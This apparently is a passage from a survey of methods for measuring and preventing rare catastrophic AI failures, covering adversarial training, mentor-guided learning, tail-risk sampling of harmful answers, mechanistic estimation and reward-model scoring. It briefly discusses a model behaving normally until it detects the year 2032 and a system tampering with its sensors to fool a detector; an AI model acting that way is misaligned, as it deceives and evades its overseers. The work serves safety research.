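Ziegler gives several likely reasons. The team had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so the contractors mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier was trained on few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once during the last round, so contractors could reuse the same tricks.

The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and one reader found that GPT-3 recognised the exploding eyes when asked to go through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas, one of Ziegler's co-authors, replied that this was unsurprising because the attack targeted a different model. The important question is how easily the same tools could find a passage that GPT-3, or today's much stronger models, would misclassify.

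The team moved on to simpler tasks in which a program can check for failures. Ziegler recommended defining catastrophe narrowly and training against a broader definition, to leave a safety margin. He also wanted tasks in which causing a catastrophe takes skill. A weak classifier can miss an injury by misreading a sentence, but a system can't accidentally hack the data centre it runs in. A system skilled enough to hack it should also be able to learn not to.

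### Making survival the objective

Adversarial training looks for danger before a system acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that learns while it acts. At each of T steps the agent sees an input, and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ of an action is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The agent's overall chance of avoiding a catastrophe is the product

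μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own. The definition of μ already takes earlier steps into account, so the steps don't have to be independent.

Plaut and colleagues aim for both total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The standard goal is only that average regret go to zero, which allows total regret to keep growing, for example as √T.

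Total regret can shrink as T, the planned length of the run, grows, even though risks accumulate. An agent that has to last longer can be more careful from the start, so its total risk over a million steps can be lower than a less careful agent's total over a thousand.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because the world shows only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. To learn anything about inputs on which it hasn't asked, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. If the mentor would take action y at an input x′, then taking y at another input x lowers the chance of survival by at most

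L × distance between x and x′

compared with what the mentor would do at x. If L is 1 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, borrowing the earlier answer costs at most one percentage point of survival at that step.

### When asking isn't enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with a perfect mentor and local generalisation, an agent's worst-case expected regret goes to 1 if the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help goes to zero. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The theorem holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them all in advance.

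The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk. The other carries a risk of L/(2f) in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges. The safe action varies between sections without any pattern, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others.

Suppose L is 1 and an agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps, with 10,000 sections. The agent never asks in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there. It makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000.

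The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. In one version of the theorem, the class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of actions. Inputs must also be random, and no group of inputs can be more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The other version lets an adversary choose the inputs but requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

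The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It queries the mentor at random times and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes. Most of the time, it follows a policy drawn according to these weights. To limit how dangerous each mistake can be, it first looks for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action, and it asks for help if it finds none.

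With inputs of n dimensions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

number of mistakes ≈ T^(1/(2n+1))

cost of each mistake ≈ T^(−2/(2n+1))

total regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1))

For one dimension and a million steps, that is 100 mistakes with a loss of 0.0001 each, for a total of 0.01. Plaut and colleagues prove the same bound when regret is the difference between sums of payoffs instead of products, as expected when the total risk is small.

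The bounds deteriorate quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For a million steps they scale as follows.

| Dimensions of the input | Total regret | Steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

With 10 dimensions, a run would need 10^42 steps before this bound fell to 0.01. Language models represent text in thousands of dimensions, so although the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, it guarantees very little at any realistic scale.

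### When actions change what comes next

The first model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it can't represent an action that leads to states the mentor would never have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) runs the two separately from the same starting point and compares the rewards they collect. If the mentor reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the agent gets trapped in one that gives 0, the agent's regret is nearly T.

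They prove that both total regret and the number of requests for help can grow more slowly than T. This guarantees only that average regret per step goes to zero, but here that is enough to make falling into a permanent trap rare. An agent with a fixed 1% chance of falling into such a trap early on would have an expected regret of about 1% of T, which exceeds the bound once T is large.

The proof treats leaving the places where the mentor might have gone as a catastrophe. If the total chance of leaving is δ, the agent loses at most about δT in reward over T steps, and the guarantee for the first model makes δ shrink as T grows. For one dimension and a million steps, the scaling term for both regret and requests to the mentor is about 32,000. For 10 dimensions, it is more than half a million. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they expect that starting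 the agent with a dataset could improve the bounds considerably.

Kosoy had already proved a bound of this kind for a finite number of states and hypotheses about the environment. The agent acts without asking its advisor only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. The advisor never enters traps, so the action is safe unless the agent has wrongly ruled out the true hypothesis. Requests to the advisor scale as the fourth root of the horizon, a factor of about 32 for a million rounds. But the bounds also grow faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so a thousand hypotheses multiply them by more than 30,000. One advantage over the later work is that the agent can learn to outperform its advisor, who only has to avoid traps and sometimes take the best action.

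*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) does not require a finite number of states. Its pessimistic agent at least matches a mentor's performance. It also avoids causing unprecedented events, up to a chosen level of complexity, with a probability the developer can set as high as they like. This covers unprecedented disasters without anyone having to define a disaster. However, the paper offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

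### How safe is the mentor?

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor, so their guarantees offer little protection if the mentor is careless. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk at each step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent with no regret does no better. They acknowledge this and suggest that it may be better not to use AI at all where no mentor is almost always safe.

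A mentor's job is easier in one way than that of the people who label comparisons, because a labeller has to notice what is wrong with a response, while a mentor only has to know something safe to do, and "ask a pharmacist" is often safe enough. But the theorems assume that the mentor's policy stays the same from the first request to the last, and people get tired. A mentor who makes a mistake once in 10,000 requests would make about 10 over the 100,000 requests in the table's first row, in addition to any the agent makes.

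### Are similar cases similarly dangerous?

I think local generalisation is the less plausible assumption for language. Questions about 0.5 mg and 5 mg of a drug look almost identical, but an answer that is safe for one may be fatal for the other. A larger L allows for this, but the regret bound grows in proportion to L. If two inputs 0.001 apart differ by 50 percentage points in the chance of survival, L is at least 500. The table's regret bound of 0.01 then becomes 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

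In a similar example from Plaut and colleagues, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, they argue, a good encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this encoding, only how far each new input is from earlier ones. But it has to measure those distances perfectly, and a measure that separates cases by their consequences already contains much of what the agent is supposed to learn. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly remains a major open problem.

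Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Without one, any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. The paper proves that this is impossible with few requests for help, even when the class is learnable and the inputs are random.

The requirement of a learnable class is also hard to meet. Nobody has a list of simple policies that is sure to contain a doctor's. Even with such a list, the algorithm from the 2024 paper might have to keep weights for about 10^56 policies if the class has VC dimension 10 and the algorithm runs for a million steps on one-dimensional inputs. The version for inputs chosen by an adversary excludes some very simple classes, such as rules that warn above a certain dose, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite. Plaut and colleagues show that agents can still succeed with at least some of these classes.

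More crudely, a developer who can recognise dangerous topics can send every question about them to a person. In the running example, a perfect topic filter would send only 100 cases in a million. Suppose a realistic filter sends 10,000 and catches 99 of the 100 critical ones, leaving Model B to handle one critical case alone. If Model B gets half of such cases wrong and each error is a catastrophe, there is still a 50% chance of a catastrophe in every million cases.

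## How can failures too rare for a test set be measured?

The example states that model B gets half of critical cases wrong, so the chance of a catastrophe is easy to calculate when a topic filter leaves B only one critical case in a million. The developer of a real system has to measure the failure rate, and the obvious way is to run the system many times and count the failures.

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

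(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A test of 1,000 cases with no failures therefore only rules out rates above 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

Safety is even harder to demonstrate for long runs. For a 99% chance of completing T steps without a catastrophe, the risk per step has to be below about 0.01/T. Showing that the risk is this low takes a test of 300 × T steps with no catastrophes.

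Estimating a failure rate takes more data than bounding it. If each of n trials fails with probability p, the typical relative error of the failure count is 1/√(np), so estimating a one-in-a-million rate to within 10% takes about 100 failures, or 100 million trials.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Most safety tests take one answer to each prompt, so they can miss rare failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that put 313 harmful requests to five open models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The first test took a single answer to each request, built from the most probable token at every step. The second drew 10,000 random answers to each. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

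| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also changed with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests with 1,000.

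Some of these failures could be the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag 63% of requests at least once even if every answer was harmless. But it flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms are equally common for every model, they can't occur in more than about 1 in 50,000 answers, which is too rare to account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0%.

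Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing from a different distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the difference. Write p(x) for the probability that the real model gives response x, q(x) for the probability that a less safe variant gives it, and h(x) for the judge's verdict, which is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. Then

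probability of harm = average over responses from the variant of [ h(x) × p(x) / q(x) ]

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might produce, so both p(x) and q(x) are easy to compute. The formula is exact as long as the variant can produce every harmful response that the real model can.

Suppose the real model gives one particular harmful answer once in 100,000 tries, and the variant gives it half the time. Each time the variant gives that answer, it counts as 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, of a failure. If the variant gives it in 50 of 100 samples, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 100, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the real model's rate. With 100 samples, the typical error is 10% of the true rate. Counting the real model's failures directly would take about 10 million samples to be as accurate.

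Gains in practice are much smaller, because a model can give many different harmful answers and no variant gives them in the same proportions as the real model. Suppose the real model also gives a second harmful answer 9 times in 100,000, but the variant gives it only once in 10,000. The true failure rate is now 1 in 10,000. In 99% of tests with 100 samples, the second answer never appears and the estimate is about ten times too low. In nearly all of the rest, it appears once and the estimate is about 90 times too high. The estimate is correct on average, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

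Angell and colleagues made their variants by altering each model's internal activity while it generated text. They tuned the variants to limit how much the estimates varied, partly by keeping the variants close to the original model. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples, and overall the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

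That comparison checks the method only for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Rarer failures usually don't appear in 10,000 ordinary samples, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, which is far too low for the counts to confirm. The method also needs access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on a closed model.

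An accurate estimate for one prompt may also not hold when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them better at eliciting harmful answers. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. A developer therefore has to know about untested prompts as well as rare answers to tested ones.

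(Importance sampling isn't the only way to find rare outputs. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt sampling methods from statistical physics. Their experiments concern the readability of simple stories, so they don't yet show how well the methods measure harm.)

### Forecasting from the worst prompts in the test

If a few prompts carry most of the risk, the worst prompt in a million is probably much worse than the worst in a thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how much worse. For each test prompt they measure p, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question, and convert it to a score:

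s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution takes one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the far tail is approximately a straight line:

log(share of prompts scoring above s) = a × s + b

The method fits a and b, with a negative, by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set, then extends the line beyond them. To forecast the score of the worst of n prompts, it sets the share to 1/n and solves for s.

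This means that if p is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the most dangerous 1 in 100 have a failure probability of at least 10^(−6), and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%. The forecast can therefore include a prompt that fails once in 60 tries, even if no prompt in the test failed more than once in 10,000.

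The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts it is based on. If the worst prompt in that test had a failure probability of 10^(−4.5), about a third as high, the forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000 would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the ten highest, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts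 were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for forecasts from the ten highest scores. Underestimates matter more than the average error if developers use a forecast to decide whether to release a model.

In most of these tests, "failure" meant producing one fixed sentence, whose probability can be computed in a single pass through the model, but a real harmful answer can take many forms. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a telling keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, but the probabilities were also much higher, which makes large errors on this scale less likely. Angell and colleagues used their own importance-sampling estimates instead of a fixed sentence and also forecast well, but their forecast covered only slightly more than twice as many prompts as the test.

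The same forecasts can give the chance that at least one of n answers is harmful, which can be high even if no single prompt is especially dangerous.

All of these experiments cover deployments at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but that is several powers of ten beyond the experiments and would take too many samples to check directly. The forecasts will probably fail if the distribution of prompts changes, for instance because attackers learn from failed attempts or people find new uses for the model. They will probably also fail if the ten worst prompts in the test are not far enough into the tail to lie on the line.

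A failure is more worrying if its cause never arises in the test. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its answers to prompts set in 2026 might show no sign of the problem, in which case no curve fitted to them would predict it.

### Estimating risk from a network's internals

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network itself, without finding any input on which it fails. The method assumes a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic response and 0 for any other. If the detector is also a neural network, it can be joined to the model to form one longer network, and the task is then to estimate how often that network outputs 1.

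The method starts with a probability distribution over inputs, such as a normal distribution. It approximates how the first layer changes this distribution, uses the result as the input to the second layer, and continues through the last layer. The estimate is the probability that the last layer outputs 1. In the simplest version, the method represents each layer by the average activity of its units and the covariances between them.

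Analyzing a network can make it possible to estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling, because the probabilities of independent conditions can be multiplied. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe detector outputs 1 only when three conditions hold at once. Each has a probability of one in a million, and an analysis of the network shows that they are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^(−18). Measuring the three conditions separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas observing all three together would take about 10^18. But if the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher. The hard part is therefore finding out how the pieces of a network depend on each other.

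When it made the proposal, the Alignment Research Center had not managed to beat importance sampling in experiments. *Low probability estimation in language models* set up a simple test for both kinds of method: given random inputs of a certain type, how often will a small language model rank a particular token first? Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same test on models with one, two and four layers. The true probabilities lay between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5), and came from running about 4 billion random inputs through each model. (Even that gives only about four occurrences of the rarest events.)

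Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimate was zero. An earlier method that recombines parts of the network's internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a set of typical internal states, discards those furthest from producing the token, copies the rest with slight variations, and repeats with a stricter cut-off. If one state in ten is kept at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

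Which method came out best depended on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. The original test used the loss

q/p − log(q/p) − 1

where q is the true probability and p the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose the asymmetry. With roughly equal penalties for errors in either direction, their method was the most accurate for two of the three models and tied for the third. With a much heavier penalty for underestimates, the method that overestimates did better. A developer deciding whether a catastrophe is rare enough to accept would probably prefer the second loss, and therefore the less accurate method.

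The Alignment Research Center's strongest results so far are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study simple layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm tracks averages, covariances and higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. For a network with a fixed number of layers, a width of n units and a small target error ε, sampling takes computing time proportional to n²/ε², while the new algorithm's is proportional to n/ε².

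Wu and colleagues' algorithm estimated how often networks 256 units wide would produce an output above a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, although a sample of 5,695 would have only a 1% chance of containing such an event. The algorithm remained better than every alternative they tried until the probability was close to 1 in 57 million.

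The algorithm's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. In estimates of the average output, it fell from a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers to between 10 and 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version of the algorithm did worse than sampling.

Training is a bigger obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method treats a network's activity as nearly normally distributed and tracks the main departures from that distribution. Training can make particular higher-order departures much more important, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track. The center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says good estimates for trained networks are difficult to produce "even for tiny models".

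The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a long-term plan to watch a network during training and record structure as it forms. The record would guide the estimator, and developers would then train the model to reduce its estimated probability of catastrophe. Wu and colleagues point out that an accurate estimate would include dangerous events that ordinary training may never sample. They tested training on estimates in a toy problem, where one small network learned to imitate another, and found that it worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

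Much of the plan is still missing. The research group has not fully solved even one non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to guide an estimator. It also needs a way to handle real prompts, which don't come from a known formula.

The newest results, from 4 December 2026, are mixed. The research rests on a conjecture that an estimate from a network's internals can always at least match sampling, provided that it has a suitable explanation of the network's structure. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report on a stronger conjecture, that such an estimate can always do strictly better. Sampling's squared error falls like 1/n as the number of samples n grows, so the sum of these errors over all n is infinite. The stronger conjecture requires the corresponding sum for the estimate to be finite, which amounts to a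 logarithmic speed-up. Hilton and colleagues found estimators that achieve this for several mathematical problems, such as estimating the share of possible answers that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, proving that the speed-up is not always possible. The counterexample does not refute the weaker conjecture, and the main open question is still whether trained networks have enough structure to allow much larger gains.

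### Which failures, and how bad?

Importance sampling, forecasts and estimates from a model's internals all measure how often a judge or detector would flag a failure. If the judge never flags a particular harm, the estimated probability of that harm is zero, no matter how many samples or layers the estimate uses.

A judge can be useful even if it recognises a harm only occasionally. The Alignment Research Center considers a system that tampers with its sensors so skilfully that the detector catches it once in a trillion times. No test would include that one case, but an estimator accurate at such low probabilities could reveal the tampering, and training could then reduce it. This is a good reason to work on estimating very small probabilities, although no current method is close to that accurate on a trained model.

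The estimates also don't measure how bad a failure is, so someone has to rate the severity of failures or at least decide which errors to count. In the running example, if the judge counts every error, model B looks safer than model A even when both failure rates are estimated perfectly. If the judge counts only critical errors, the rates are zero for A and 50 in a million for B.

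## How should reward models be scored if some mistakes cost far more than others?

The designers of reward-model benchmarks also have to decide which errors to count, and most of them count every error once. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), most prompts come with one correct response and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it gives the correct response the highest score. Ranking accuracy is the share of prompts it passes, and random scores would achieve 25%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety, and the final score is the plain average of the six results. (One domain, in which several answers are equally good, uses a different formula.)

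A random draw of 1,865 comparisons from the running example would have an 83% chance of containing no critical ones. Model A would score about 98% and model B about 99%, so B would rank higher.

Averaging by domain could change this. If critical comparisons had one of the six domains to themselves, A would come first, with 98.3% to B's 90.8%. Each critical error would count as much as about 2,000 routine ones in the original million comparisons, but that weight comes from the number of domains, not from an estimate of harm. The actual safety domain in RewardBench 2 covers when a response should comply with a request and when it should refuse, and every error within it still counts the same.

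### Does accuracy predict how good the trained policy will be?

Even when all mistakes are equally serious, a benchmark score is useful only if reward models that score well produce good policies. Whether they do depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. Benchmark scores predicted the results well, with a correlation of 0.87.

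Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. All the decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Earlier, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse performance after RLHF.

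Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one explanation. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt. If a reward model gives four responses 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 in the right order, its accuracy is perfect, but all four are so close to the average that training hardly changes the policy. What matters is the reward variance, meaning how much the reward varies among the responses that the policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues prove that

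training time for a given improvement ≥ constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

A variance a thousand times smaller therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer, however accurate the reward model is.

The test used a language model of 2.8 billion parameters and six reward models, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. The table shows how well various properties of the six reward models predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts.

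| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not establish a general rule. The sample of six is small, and Razin and colleagues built one of the six to make their point, by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy trained for long on an inaccurate reward eventually exploits the reward's errors. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, which helps explain why benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 results so well.

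Reward variance is an average over prompts, so it can be high even when it is close to zero on critical prompts. If a reward model gave almost the same score to every answer about drug doses, training would do little to improve the policy's answers on that topic, even if the reward model ranked all the answers correctly.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask what each kind of reward error does to training. They analyse a simplified policy that responds to a single prompt. The policy holds a number for each response, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, training changes each logit at the rate

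probability of the response × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

So a response gains only if its reward is above average, and common responses gain faster than rare ones.

Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all the others have −1. The policy initially gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time, so its average reward is −0.44. The mediocre response's logit then rises about 26 times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon gives the mediocre response almost every time, its average reward approaches 0.8, and progress nearly stops. Shang and colleagues prove that this slowdown can last arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

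If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best response is above it, so the error makes training faster. Shang and colleagues sort errors by their effects on training.

| Error in the reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because the policy may learn to give the bad response |
| A bad but common response gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall around it |
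| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's average | Usually benign, because the response doesn't gain probability |
| A very rare response gets a wrong score | Benign, because the response hardly affects training |
| A mediocre but common response scores too low | Beneficial, because training can reach the best response sooner |

The fourth row seems to contradict the earlier result that optimisation can make rare errors common. The difference is the amount of training. Shang and colleagues show that wrong scores on a set of responses change the policy's behaviour by at most a share ε if the set's starting probability is no more than

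2ε / (D × e^(10B²T))

where D is the largest error, B is a bound on the size of the numbers that describe each response, and T is the training time. With ε at 1% and the other quantities equal to 1, the responses must start with a probability below about 1 in a million. Doubling the training time lowers that to about 1 in 24 billion. The guarantee is also weak for catastrophes, since a change of up to 1% in behaviour could turn a one-in-a-million disaster into a one-in-a-hundred one.

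Shang and colleagues use the third row of the table to adjust ranking accuracy. Ordinary accuracy counts a prompt as correct if every rejected response scores below the chosen one. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

highest reward of a rejected response < the larger of (reward of the chosen response, policy's average reward on the prompt)

A reward model might give the chosen response a score of 1 and a rejected one a score of 2, when the policy's average is 3. This counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training will probably move the policy away from both responses. Harm-aware accuracy depends on the policy, so the same reward model can score well for one policy and badly for another.

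To test the new score, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. As in Razin and colleagues' experiment, a separate reward model supplied the "true" reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to prompts whose responses the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. Scores on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain much less well than scores on the training prompts.

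Shang and colleagues use "harm" to mean slower progress in training, not harm to people. Suppose a policy usually answers questions about drug doses with "ask a pharmacist", which is safe but mediocre. A reward model that scored this answer too low would be making a beneficial error in their sense, because the policy would move on to giving the exact dose sooner. But if the reward model also had trouble telling the right dose from a dangerous one, the policy would lose its safe answer and might learn a deadly one.

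Harm-aware accuracy also gives every remaining error the same weight. If it excluded half of each model's routine errors and half of its critical ones, A would have 9,999 errors left and B about 5,025, so B would still rank first. A developer could weight each remaining error by the severity of its real-world consequences, which would account for effects on both training and the world, but Shang and colleagues did not test this.

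### Graded labels and the size of mistakes

A score can also measure how large errors are, rather than only count them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models on graded labels, with seven steps from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The method learns thresholds along with the rewards, so that a small reward gap between two responses corresponds to "about equal", a gap beyond the next threshold to "slightly better", and so on.

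Afsharrad and colleagues compared their graded model with a standard Bradley-Terry model on the original RewardBench. The graded model made 282 errors and the standard one made 433. When the graded model ranked a pair wrongly, the margin averaged 0.501 and was always below 2.5. The standard model's wrong margins averaged 3.827 and went up to about 20. They conclude that their model errs mainly on ambiguous cases and with low confidence.

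The lower number of errors is a real improvement, but the smaller margins may reflect only the scale of the rewards. Dividing all of the standard model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average error margin to 0.50 and its largest to about 2.6 without changing any ranking. The average and maximum margins differ between the two models by nearly the same factor, as they would if only the scale had changed.

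The training method is another reason to doubt the comparison of error margins. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model fits all its labels, multiplying every reward and threshold by the same number above 1 lowers the loss, so the loss alone does not fix the scale of the rewards. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds, and its strength helps determine the size of the reward gaps. The standard model has no thresholds, so this penalty does not apply to it. A fairer comparison would divide each model's error margins by the typical gap between its rewards on correctly ranked pairs.

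The standard model also doesn't use the grades, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from the thresholds. Against three simpler methods that use the same grades, the best version of the new method had the highest RewardBench average in three of six combinations of dataset and language model.

Even on a common scale, an error margin, like log loss, reflects the reward model's confidence rather than the harm a mistake would do. Grades are also limited, because the top one, "significantly better", could describe both a corrected dose and a much clearer explanation. Still, grades contain information a model can learn. On 448 held-out comparisons, the new method predicted the grade to within one step 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the best of the simpler methods after Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to its trained model.

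### Tests that rate how bad an error is

Researchers who evaluate language models, as opposed to reward models, have tried several ways of recording severity.

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open models and rated the answers in half steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (confident fabrication). The paper borrows a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

log₁₀(number of errors of severity m or more) = a − b × m

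A smaller b means that severe errors make up a larger share of a model's errors. By human ratings, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrongly, but their values of b were 0.655 and 1.122. According to the formula, errors become about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 times rarer for Ministral. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. With AI judges instead of human raters, 31 did.

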